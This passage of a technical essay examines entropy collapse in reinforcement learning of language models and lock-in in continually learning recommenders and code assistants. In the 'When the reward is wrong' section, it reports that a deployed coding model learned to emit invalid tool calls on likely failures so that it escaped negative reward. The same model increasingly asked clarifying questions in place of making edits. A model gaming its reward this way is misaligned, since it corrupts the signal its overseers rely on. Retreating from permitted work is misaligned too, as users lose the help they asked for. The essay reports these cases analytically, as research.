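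Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematics problems. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

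The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### One prompt and three answers

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options it has:

H = −Σ p ln p

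Entropy is zero if one option has all the probability, and ln 3, or about 1.10, if three options are equally likely. For language models, researchers usually calculate it over the possible next tokens and average it over all the tokens in a batch.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It gives X, which is right, 60% of the time; Y, which is also right but uses a different method, 10% of the time; and Z, which is wrong, 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.7. If each answer has its own score, the average softmax policy gradient update raises X's score by η × 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18η and Y's by only η × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03η. X and Y receive the same reward, but X's score rises six times as much because the model gives X six times as often.

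The table shows what happens if training follows this average update in small steps. The last column gives the chance that a group of eight answers contains no signal.

| Right answers | X | Y | Z | Entropy | Groups without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.90 | 6% |
| 95% | 89% | 6% | 5% | 0.42 | 66% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.19 | 92% |

Y becomes rarer although it is always right. The difference between e^(−score of Y) and e^(−score of X) stays constant during this training, so Y's score can rise by at most 0.18 in total. X's score grows without limit, so Y's probability goes to zero.

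The model loses nothing on this prompt, since X is right. But it uses the same parameters for every prompt. If X is a shortcut that works only on easy problems and Y is a method that also works on hard ones, the model may have almost stopped using Y by the time a hard problem requires it. Its groups of answers to the hard problems may then all be wrong, which again leaves no signal to learn from. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that starts with almost no right answers. With an unsuitable prompt, a one-billion-parameter model solved 0.08% of school mathematics problems, so only about 40 of 6,400 groups of eight would have contained a right answer.

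Entropy does not have to fall in every update. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived a first approximation for the change at one step. If each token has its own independent effect on the parameters, the change is proportional to

−η · E[A · L · π],

where A is a token's advantage, π its probability, and L its log-probability minus the average log-probability. Reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy, while reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. A well-trained model's likeliest answers are often right, so entropy usually falls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a matching experiment, in which training without the negative advantages caused the most severe collapse and training without the positive ones kept entropy high.

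### The 2025 account and the runs behind it

In 2025, Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve described the relation between entropy and performance R. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give it as

R = −a · e^H + b,

with constants a and b. On this account, a model improves by giving up entropy and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when no entropy is left. If entropy starts at 0.6, the model has made 87% of the possible gain by the time it has fallen to 0.1. A bound that they credit to Shen suggests why progress then stops. Without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most 2H, so a model with almost no entropy barely changes.

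Entropy often falls early in training. In *iGRPO* (2026), the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with GRPO fell from 2.45 to 0.60 in the first tenth of the run, reached 0.42 by 30%, and stayed there. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO's entropy was mostly gone after about 175 steps, and the test score stopped rising at around the same time.

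Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small agent that learned to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. As it fell, the answers in each group became more alike, their rewards differed less, and learning stalled. Verma notes that the run still appeared to be working because nothing crashed.

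Performance can also get worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studied models that had first learned to imitate example answers for different lengths of time. The model trained longest this way, for 5.8 passes through the data, already had very low entropy, which fell from 0.013 to 0.005 between steps 50 and 200 of reinforcement learning. The chance that at least one of ten answers was right fell from 53% to 18%, and the chance that a single answer was right fell from 8.5% to 2%. A model that becomes more reliable by losing rare but useful answers should do better on the single-answer measure, so this run lost accuracy as well as variety.

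### Low entropy without a stall

Entropy can fall simply because the model has learned which answers are right. In the example above, entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.19 while accuracy rises from 70% to 99%. Hou's main experiment, which used a better prompt, shows the same pattern in a real model. Entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 in the first 120 steps and then stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 for the remaining 80. Accuracy more than doubled over the 200 steps, and one of the two runs reached its best score at the end.

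Two models can also have very different entropy and perform about equally well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compared one update per batch of answers with two. With two updates, the model had about a fifth as much entropy (0.023 against 0.118), but its average accuracy on the main benchmarks was 44.8%, against 44.1% with one. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) advises against using entropy to measure exploration because it does not always predict later performance.

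In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising entropy prevents the stall. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in three runs. One used ordinary GRPO, one added a reward for entropy to the training objective, and one added it to the reward for each answer. After 500 steps, all three continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500. Both additions had raised entropy, but neither led to higher final accuracy. The familiar pattern of accuracy levelling off as entropy runs out was clear in an average over 12 runs, but entropy followed quite different paths under different training methods.

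They therefore prefer the term "premature convergence" and blame updates that sharpen the model's preferences too strongly. Under GRPO, the difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is about 3.0 when one of eight answers is right, 2.0 when four are, and 3.0 when seven are. The model thus keeps receiving strong updates on prompts it has nearly mastered.

Their remedy, reward budgeting, gives each prompt a total reward of 1, split equally among the right answers. If k answers are right, the difference in advantage is 1/k, so it falls from 1 to 1/7 as k rises from one to seven. This has the same effect as subtracting the group average from each reward and dividing that prompt's learning rate by k, so each prompt in effect gets its own learning rate, which falls as the model improves on it.

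Reward budgeting raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5% under GRPO, and by 3 to 5 points under five other methods. Entropy mostly fell further with reward budgeting than without it. Some of the benchmarks are small, and the ten-point gains on two of them each amount to three problems out of 30. But the average improved for both models tested and under all six methods, which is good evidence that a model can get past a plateau without more entropy.

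Petrenko and colleagues viewed entropy more favourably. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. Checkpoints that had kept more entropy over the whole run tended to score higher on AppWorld, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, and less clearly on competition mathematics. The final level of entropy mattered less than how it changed during the run. The two findings are compatible, because Jia and colleagues raised entropy for a limited time and then stopped, while Petrenko and colleagues' methods controlled it throughout. But these methods also change which answers the model reinforces, so their success does not prove that entropy itself made the difference.

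### Bonuses and clipping

The most direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy H, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the training objective. Verma tried this in the second and third versions of the search agent and found no β that worked for a whole run. A small β did not stop the collapse, and a large one made the agent produce incoherent text because the objective now rewarded uncertainty itself. A fixed β cannot adjust as the pressure towards low entropy changes during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also calls fixed coefficients brittle. It tested a bonus that switches on and off to hold entropy near a target, which helped but required someone to choose the target.

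Penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point can also slow the fall in entropy. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a small model learned to turn questions into database queries. Without the penalty, its entropy collapsed within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled. With a small penalty that shrank to zero by step 80, the model kept learning past step 100 and ended about 2% more accurate.

A third approach changes clipping, which limits how much the model can learn from one batch. GRPO often makes several updates from the same answers. Once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote the answer, clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability further. For tokens with a negative advantage, the limit is usually 0.8 times. Under the upper limit, a token that starts at 50% can gain about ten percentage points, but one that starts at 1% can gain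 only 0.2.

A change known as Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, typically to 1.28. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that this helps because the updates that the upper limit blocks would mostly have raised entropy, while those that the lower limit blocks would mostly have reduced it.

Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse in Verma's fourth version. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), it prevented the collapse of Qwen3-8B, but performance still stalled later. Too much entropy is also harmful. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) used different clipping limits to raise or lower entropy, and performance suffered in both cases. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) compared several entropy schedules and got the best results when entropy fell linearly.

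Verma's fifth version added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues. In this run, it blocked updates for the 0.02% of tokens where high probability and high advantage coincided most strongly. According to the formula above, these tokens contribute most to the fall in entropy. Entropy fluctuated, then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy on two sets of questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers. Verma later found that this version's best scores were 7 to 11 points lower on sets of 500 questions, though it was still the best of the five versions.

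### Collapse from rounding errors

Rounding errors may have caused some reported collapses. To apply clipping, the software divides a token's new probability by its old one. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software first rounds the logarithms of both probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Turning the difference of the logarithms back into a ratio magnifies upward errors more than downward ones, so the ratio comes out too high on average.

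Tokens that are becoming more likely then hit the upper limit too early, and tokens that are becoming less likely hit the lower limit too late. This is the opposite of what Clip-Higher does. Entropy had collapsed in a Clip-Higher run on AppWorld, but when Petrenko and colleagues stopped the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, it rose rapidly instead.

Rounding cannot be the only cause, since the three-answer example loses entropy even with exact arithmetic. But it makes older reports harder to interpret if they don't describe how the software calculated the ratios.

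### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, tried to rescue a run after its entropy had collapsed. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research answers using web pages and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. They diagnose premature collapse only when entropy shows a sharp, sustained fall and the score for correct answers plateaus.

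When the test detected a collapse, they restored the model and the optimizer's internal state from the step 20 checkpoint. They raised the coefficient of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cut the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. By step 25, entropy had recovered and the model scored higher on validation questions than the original run, which had continued without the changes.

This suggests that the plateau was not the limit of what the model could learn. Tai and colleagues changed the bonus and the learning rate together, so we can't tell which change helped. Returning to step 20 and sampling new answers might have improved the result even without those changes. The experiment also doesn't show whether the collapsed model could have recovered without going back.

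### What the learning rate contributes

Petrenko and colleagues' formula contains the learning rate η as a multiplier, so halving η halves the entropy lost per step. To the same approximation, it also halves the reward gained per step. The model follows the same path more slowly, and the table for the three answers would look the same at any small η. A lower rate can therefore delay a collapse without leaving the model with more entropy at a given level of accuracy. Larger steps and noisy updates can break this relation, by an amount that can only be measured experimentally.

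Few experiments vary the learning rate alone. Hou did so with OLMo-2 1B, the model with a billion parameters, using one run of 80 steps at each of three rates:

| Learning rate | Accuracy at step 80 | Entropy at step 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 45.4%, still rising | 0.516 |
| 0.00001 | 52.6% | 0.143 |
| 0.00003 | 37.2%, after a peak of 47.8% at step 30 | not reported |

Of the two lower rates, the higher one left less entropy but gave better accuracy, as one would expect if it had only moved the model further along the same path. The highest rate damaged the model, which Hou calls divergence, and the run was too short to show whether the model would have recovered.

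*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether a fixed learning rate is harmful, because it compares a fixed rate with one that decays. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems in batches of 64. Under a fixed rate, the model's performance collapsed with every training method they tried. A rate that rose briefly and then declined to 15% of its peak prevented the collapse.

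The decaying schedule also had a lower average rate, a little over half the peak, so a lower fixed rate might have worked as well. Kazakov and Javat also cite a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that fixed rates were stable with large batches, which make each update less noisy. They attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of updates, schedule and other settings.

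*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a constant learning rate after a short warm-up for GRPO and PPO, because engineers seldom know how long such training will last, and the usual rate, around 0.000001, is already very low. Decaying the rate does not guarantee variety. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studied the loss of diversity in training whose learning rate decayed.

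Nearly all these experiments trained models before release, on prepared problems and for at most about a thousand steps. They can show that a model stayed on a plateau for a whole training run, which is at most lasting lock-in, but not that it would have stayed there permanently. The proof that softmax policy gradient always finds the best action doesn't rule out permanent lock-in in language models, because it assumes a separate score for each action, while language models share parameters across all their answers.

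Petrenko and colleagues' two-task experiment comes closest to testing a model that has to keep learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. In both orders, models trained with GRPO learned the second task less well, averaged over three runs, than models trained with methods that preserved entropy. The researchers attribute this to the GRPO models losing their ability to explore, but the checkpoints may also have differed in other ways.

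## Deployed systems that keep learning: changing conditions and feedback from users

Designers fix the learning rate so that a system can adapt when conditions change. A running average with a fixed learning rate adapts equally fast whether it has run for a day or for ten years. But softmax policy gradient, even with a fixed learning rate, adapts more slowly the longer conditions stayed the same before the change.

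### Recovery takes as long as the stable period

Suppose 60% of readers click on headline A and 50% on headline B, so Δ = 0.1, and the site starts from even odds with η = 0.1. Let y be the probability of showing B, the worse headline. If y follows its drift, 1/y rises by about 2ηΔ per reader once y is small, so after T readers

y ≈ 1/(2ηΔT).

For T = 20,000, this is 1/400, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that tastes reverse, so that B attracts 60% of readers and A attracts 50%. Before the reversal, A's score gained on B's by an average of 2ηΔy(1 − y) per reader. It now loses the same amount on average at every value of y, so the scores retrace their path and the site needs another 20,000 readers to get back to even odds. Over those readers it loses about 1,965 clicks compared with always showing B, whereas over the first 20,000 it lost about 35 compared with always showing A.

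The table gives the same calculation for other stable periods. The last column assumes that the site keeps observing responses to both headlines.

| Readers before the reversal | Share still seeing B | Readers needed to return to even odds | Observations a running average needs to cover half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 1,000 | 7 |
| 20,000 | 0.26% | 20,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 | 7 |

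A higher learning rate doesn't shorten the recovery, because it speeds up the system's shift towards A as much as its shift away from it. Only the size of the new gap affects the recovery time. If B becomes better by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the recovery takes half as long.

These figures follow the average update. Real runs scatter widely around them, and some take far longer.

The speed of adaptation can therefore vary even when the learning rate is fixed. A running average moves in proportion to its error, so it responds quickly when conditions change and the error jumps. Under softmax policy gradient, the error also jumps, but the average update is multiplied by the probability of the action, so it stays small if the learner has almost stopped taking that action.

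### Experiments with sudden changes

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) tested this in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner saw what both choices would have earned, which removed sampling noise. The paper measured regret against always playing tails, the best single choice.

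The regret of softmax policy gradient grew roughly in proportion to √T, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each T. With a third action that always lost, the regret grew in proportion to T. After the switch, this useless action gave about as much reward as heads, so its score hardly fell, and the learner moved from heads to tails even more slowly.

A rival method called Hedge had almost constant regret in both versions. Hedge chooses by running totals of what each action would have earned, as the Hawk–Dove players did. But it recovers slowly. Heads builds up a lead during the first 40% of the rounds, and the total for tails takes another 40% to catch up, so Hedge prefers tails only in the last fifth. It wins during the first 40%, loses about as much during the next 40%, and wins again at the end, so it finishes level with a player who always chose tails. Regret against a single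 fixed action is therefore a poor measure of how fast a system adapts.

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows the same weakness in a game of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs changed every 3,000 iterations. After a change, Hedge and a related method slowed down significantly because their accumulated totals still reflected the old payoffs. A third method that does not rely on such totals adjusted quickly.

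Hennes and colleagues' remedy, NeuRD, removes the action's probability from the average update. A learner that sees only the reward of its chosen action then has to divide by that probability. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division makes the updates much noisier. Natural policy gradient can lock in permanently because it divides by the same probability. Morrill and colleagues propose a compromise between softmax policy gradient and NeuRD that limits the noise and keeps most of NeuRD's faster adaptation.

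*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that start out nearly certain of a wrong action. In one test, two actions were worth 0 on average and a third was worth 1. One of the actions worth 0 started with a score of 10, and the other two actions started with 0. These scores give the best action a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so if they do not change, the learner has only a 4% chance of trying it in the test's 1,000 steps. The standard update learned nothing. The paper's alternative update changes only the chosen action's score, and the changes do not shrink as that action approaches certainty. Random variation in the rewards then moves the score up and down until the learner starts trying other actions, and without that variation the alternative also failed.

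They also swapped the left and right controls after 100,000 steps of learning in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The standard method, with the settings that had worked best before the swap, had not recovered after another 100,000 steps. The alternative, which had performed about equally well before the swap, did recover. An entropy bonus did not appear to help the standard method. The difference between the methods was smaller on a second task, Acrobot.

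A designer who tunes a system under stable conditions may therefore choose settings that prevent it from adapting later. Whether other settings work better also depends on the kind of change. In MountainCar, the usual actions suddenly gave much worse results than the learner predicted, which pushed it to try others. If an action that the learner has abandoned becomes better while the usual one stays the same, the learner cannot detect the change from its own results.

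### Products that update from live use

Recommenders and advertising systems usually learn to predict what a user will do and then rank items by those predictions. These systems resemble the value-estimating learners that can abandon an option after a few bad results. Some code assistants instead use policy gradient, with rewards that depend on whether programmers accept their suggestions.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that keeps training after release. Most of its parameters belong to individual users or items, and the system sends those that have changed to the live version every few minutes. It sends the parameters that all users share only once a day, because they change more slowly.

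To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues replayed two days of recorded advertising data. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% without further training, 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a live test on an ads model, continued training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The replay could not have revealed a feedback loop, because the tested model did not influence which ads the recorded users saw.

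Not all such systems use a fixed rate. Slides by Google (2013) on predicting ad clicks give the usual learning rate as roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. In their example, the rate would be a hundred times higher for 100 Icelandic queries than for a million English ones. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) describes later techniques for online learning in Google's model for search ads.

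Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of learning from its users. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often.

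Under this reward, the model chooses between staying silent, which is safe, and showing a suggestion, which is risky. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion only 10% of the time, so showing it earns −0.15 on average, and the model learns to stay silent. Three months later, a change in programming habits raises acceptance to 40%, and showing it now earns +0.15 on average. If the model kept a separate score for each choice and made the same number of updates per day, it would need about three more months to become as likely to show the suggestion as to stay silent again. A real model shares parameters across situations, so accepted suggestions in similar code could shorten this time considerably.

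*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. The process can produce a new version every five hours from billions of tokens of user interactions. The engineers need large batches because the rewards are noisy, and they test each version before release. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

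GitHub also uses reinforcement learning for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant, but a large reasoning model grades the suggestions, so the rewards do not come directly from users' reactions.

The table shows how little companies have disclosed about the details that matter for lock-in. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the short-video platform in the third row. The paper reports that companies usually train the models behind such platforms continuously and release them at least daily.

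| System | How often users get new parameters | Learning rate | Exploration | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | every few minutes, or daily for shared parameters | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Google's ad predictions, 2013 | not stated | shrinks roughly like 1/√n | not stated | not stated |
| Short-video platform | daily or more often | not stated | no explicit strategy | not stated |
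| Cursor Tab | every 1.5 to 2 hours | not stated | random choice by the model itself | not stated |
| Cursor Composer | up to every five hours | not stated | not stated | a set of tests |

### When the reward is wrong

Jackson and colleagues also report two unwanted behaviours that Composer learned from live use. The first involved tool calls, which the model must issue in a valid format to read a file or run a command. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

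The second habit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The model could not lose reward for code it had not written, and the reward included no penalty for asking too many questions. The share of responses that contained edits fell until the engineers noticed the trend and changed the reward.

In the second case, the updates moved the model towards what the reward favoured, so a different learning rate would have changed how fast the habit developed but not its direction. From the outside, the case still looks much like lock-in, because the model moved towards a safe action and took the risky one less and less often, so it would also have collected less and less data on edits.

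### How a system's choices select its later data

The broken tool calls show how a model's behaviour can determine which examples it learns from. This happens all the time in a recommender, because users can respond only to what they see. Suppose a system predicts that a user will like 4% of cooking videos, when the true figure is 6%. If the system shows only videos with a predicted figure above 5%, the user never sees a cooking video, so the logs contain nothing that could correct the estimate. Retraining from scratch on the same logs does not help, whatever the learning rate.

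Engineering decisions can strengthen this effect. To save memory, Monolith gives an item its own parameters only after the item has appeared often enough, and deletes them after a period of inactivity. Liu and colleagues consider such items too rare to affect model quality, but an item may be rare because the system has seldom shown it. If the item has no parameters of its own, the system has more difficulty learning that users would like it.

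Su and colleagues measured how much good material a recommender overlooks in this way. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users would see only their own 5% of the videos. An ordinary comparison divides only the users and cannot measure this, because when one group discovers a good video, the system soon recommends it to the other group.

One group used the normal recommender, and the other also had slots reserved for new and little-watched videos. A video lost access to these slots once it had received a set number of positive responses. Over three months, the number of videos that received more than 10,000 further positive responses was 48% higher in the second group. For thresholds of one million and ten million, the increases were 51% and 54%. The normal system had therefore been missing future hits as well as minor successes. Part of the difference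 arose because creators in the second group responded by making more videos that did well.

To test whether this matters to users, Su and colleagues randomly hid part of the collection from some of them for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. They infer that a larger collection of discoverable videos would raise that number. This is plausible, though hiding videos is not quite the reverse of discovering them. In a separate six-week test, a ranking method that more often favoured uncertain videos raised positive responses to new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and also increased the number of satisfied daily users.

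### One extra video

The most direct field evidence that a live recommender can get stuck comes from an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For about a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each user once they had received one such video. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

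About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% *more* than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Its night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Its total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Among people who never opened the app at night, the two groups used it equally.

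Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it showed them few celebrity videos, it received too little evidence of that interest to justify changing its recommendations. They call this an "inaction zone". The extra video produced a stronger signal, and the system then changed what it showed.

The videos may instead have worked as advertisements for celebrities, changing the users rather than the recommender. To distinguish between these explanations, Luo and colleagues compared what the system recommended with how often users watched the recommendations. The recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans also tend to watch. Users also watched a larger share of what they received, but this increase did not follow the same pattern. They did not watch more live streams, which a different system selects. Both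 findings support the explanation that the recommender changed, though Luo and colleagues do not rule out that a change in users contributed.

Some details fit the theory less well. The share of recommendations that went to celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. People may watch more games late at night, in which case more night use would change the mix without any new learning about celebrities. The theory also implies that users with a moderate number of celebrity recommendations should have reacted most. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

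The slow decline in night use is also hard to interpret. The recommender may have drifted back towards its old behaviour. But it learns from all its users together, so the comparison group may also have caught up, narrowing the difference without any decline in the first group.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the system was lastingly locked into its old recommendations, as measured by engagement, the platform's own reward. Users may not have been better off when the system dropped them, since the campaign was meant to help users sleep.

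### Simulated feedback loops

Simulations let researchers follow a feedback loop for longer and vary one part at a time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), simulated users choose partly by their own taste and partly from recommendations, and the system periodically retrains on their choices. When users followed recommendations at a constant rate, each user's choices became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset tested.

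*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that the feedback loop broadened what each person bought but concentrated total purchases on fewer items. Whether different people's purchases became more alike depended on the recommender. The two studies appear to disagree about individual variety, but the answer can depend on the comparison, because recommendations may introduce people to more things than they would have found alone and then offer less variety with each retraining.

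*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) finds, in theory and in simulation, that adding noise with an average of zero does not affect whether a feedback loop exists. The loop has an upper limit, however, if users sometimes lose interest in the recommendations and start afresh. In such a model, users' interests change along with the system. It may be unclear what the system should recover to, because the tastes it originally misjudged no longer exist.

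### Tracing a failure to its cause

As far as the public record shows, nobody has traced a lasting failure of a deployed system to its fixed learning rate. The Cursor engineers found faults in the reward. The two platform experiments point to a lack of exploration. Luo and colleagues' explanation also depends on the system not responding to every observation, whereas a fixed-rate learner normally would. The simulated loops arise under periodic retraining.

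The lack of traced cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Companies seldom publish their learning rates, and a system that has settled on a mediocre choice gives its owners little reason to investigate. Several causes can also produce much the same behaviour:

| Possible cause | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate | Copies that start from the same state and differ only in learning rate settle on different behaviour |
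| Wrong reward | Measured reward stays high while users' own judgements get worse, and correcting the reward ends the problem |
| Missing exploration | Showing neglected options at random reveals that some are better than the system had estimated |
| Periodic retraining | The behaviour stays the same between retraining dates and changes only when a new model arrives |
| Loss of plasticity | A fresh network learns the same new data faster than the old one |

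Deployed models can also diverge, meaning that their error grows out of control during training. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang and Sathiamoorthy, 2023) reports that this could happen suddenly to a YouTube ranking model and make it unusable. Too high a learning rate can cause divergence in many networks, but engineers notice a useless model much sooner than one that works moderately well.

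The first test in the table is difficult to run on a live product. If all the copies learn from pooled logs, a copy that has stopped showing a good option still receives data on it from the others and may start showing it again. Each copy would have to learn only from its own users and, on a platform where the content also changes, from its own share of the content, as in Su and colleagues' design. The test would also have to last long enough to distinguish slow recovery from permanent lock-in. A few weeks would not be enough for a policy gradient system that has spent a year under stable conditions, because the average dynamics suggest that it could take about another year to recover from a reversal.

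## Preventing lock-in and what it costs

A designer can prevent lock-in by having the system never stop trying its alternatives, but each trial of a worse alternative loses some reward. Most of the examples below use two headlines that 60% and 50% of readers click, so Δ = 0.1. Without a remedy, linear reward-inaction with η = 0.1 settles permanently on the worse headline, B, in about one run in seven.

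### A floor under each action

*Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* changes linear reward-inaction by moving its end points. A click on A moves x, the probability of showing A, a fraction η of the way towards 1 − m instead of 1. A click on B moves x towards m instead of 0. Neither headline's probability can fall below the small number m. Even at x = m, some readers see A, and a click from one of them raises x by η(1 − 2m), so no state is absorbing and permanent lock-in is impossible.

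The software could also keep the original rule but choose the headline by coin toss for a random fraction 2m of readers. With two headlines, this is the same algorithm as long as the software also learns from those readers. If it doesn't, x can still converge to 0.

A very low floor prevents permanent lock-in, but the system can still stay locked in for a long time. Suppose x has fallen to the floor, m. The next reader sees A with probability m and, if shown it, clicks with probability 0.6. After a click, the diffusion estimate gives x about a 31% chance of climbing to A instead of falling back. The site therefore needs about 1/(0.19m) readers to escape, which is roughly 270 with a floor of 2% and 27,000 with a floor of 0.02%.

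The floor also costs more than its size suggests. At x = 0.98, clicks on A cannot raise x any further, while a rare click on B lowers it by almost 0.1. The drift is zero where

Δx(1 − x) = m[p_A·x − p_B(1 − x)],

and for m = 0.02 the solution is x = 0.89. The site ends up showing B to about 11% of readers, not 2%.

With many actions, a floor has to be very low or it uses up most of the choices. If a site reserves 2% of its readers for 999 inferior headlines, each of those headlines gets about one reader in 50,000.

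### Players that tremble

The same remedy works for several learners at once. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) studies learners that usually pick actions according to their current probabilities but, with a small probability λ, "tremble" and pick one uniformly at random. After each round, each learner moves its probabilities a fraction ηu of the way towards the action it took, where η is the fixed learning rate and u is the learner's payoff. The results require a finite game with unchanging payoffs, all above zero, and an η small enough that ηu is always below 1.

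Without trembles, the players are certain to end up repeating one combination of actions forever, which can be a bad one. With rare trembles, they still spend nearly all their time at such combinations, but they can move from one to another. Chasparis proved a stronger result for coordination games, in which a player who switches to its best reply never makes another player worse off. As λ and η go to zero, the players in these games spend nearly all their time at Nash equilibria.

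The proof estimates the chance that a single tremble leads to a lasting switch as roughly e^(−c/(ηu)), where u is the payoff from the new action and c is a constant of about 1.6. For ηu = 0.1, that is less than one in ten million. But the estimate counts only cases where the player repeats the new action every time after the tremble. If the old and new actions pay the same, the probability of the new action has no drift, so the chance of a switch equals that probability just after the tremble, which is 10%. The chance is higher if the new action pays more, and becomes exponentially small as η falls if it pays less. The conclusion about Nash equilibria is therefore plausible, but the formula is a poor guide to how long players take to leave a bad combination.

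A Nash equilibrium can also be worse for both players than another one. In a stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 3. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. With η = 0.06, a player who trembles from A to B while the other stays at A gets 3 and moves 18% of the way to B. A player who trembles from B to A while the other stays at B gets 1 and moves only 6% of the way to A. Trembles therefore move the players away from the better outcome more easily than from the worse one.

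### A learning rate that depends on satisfaction

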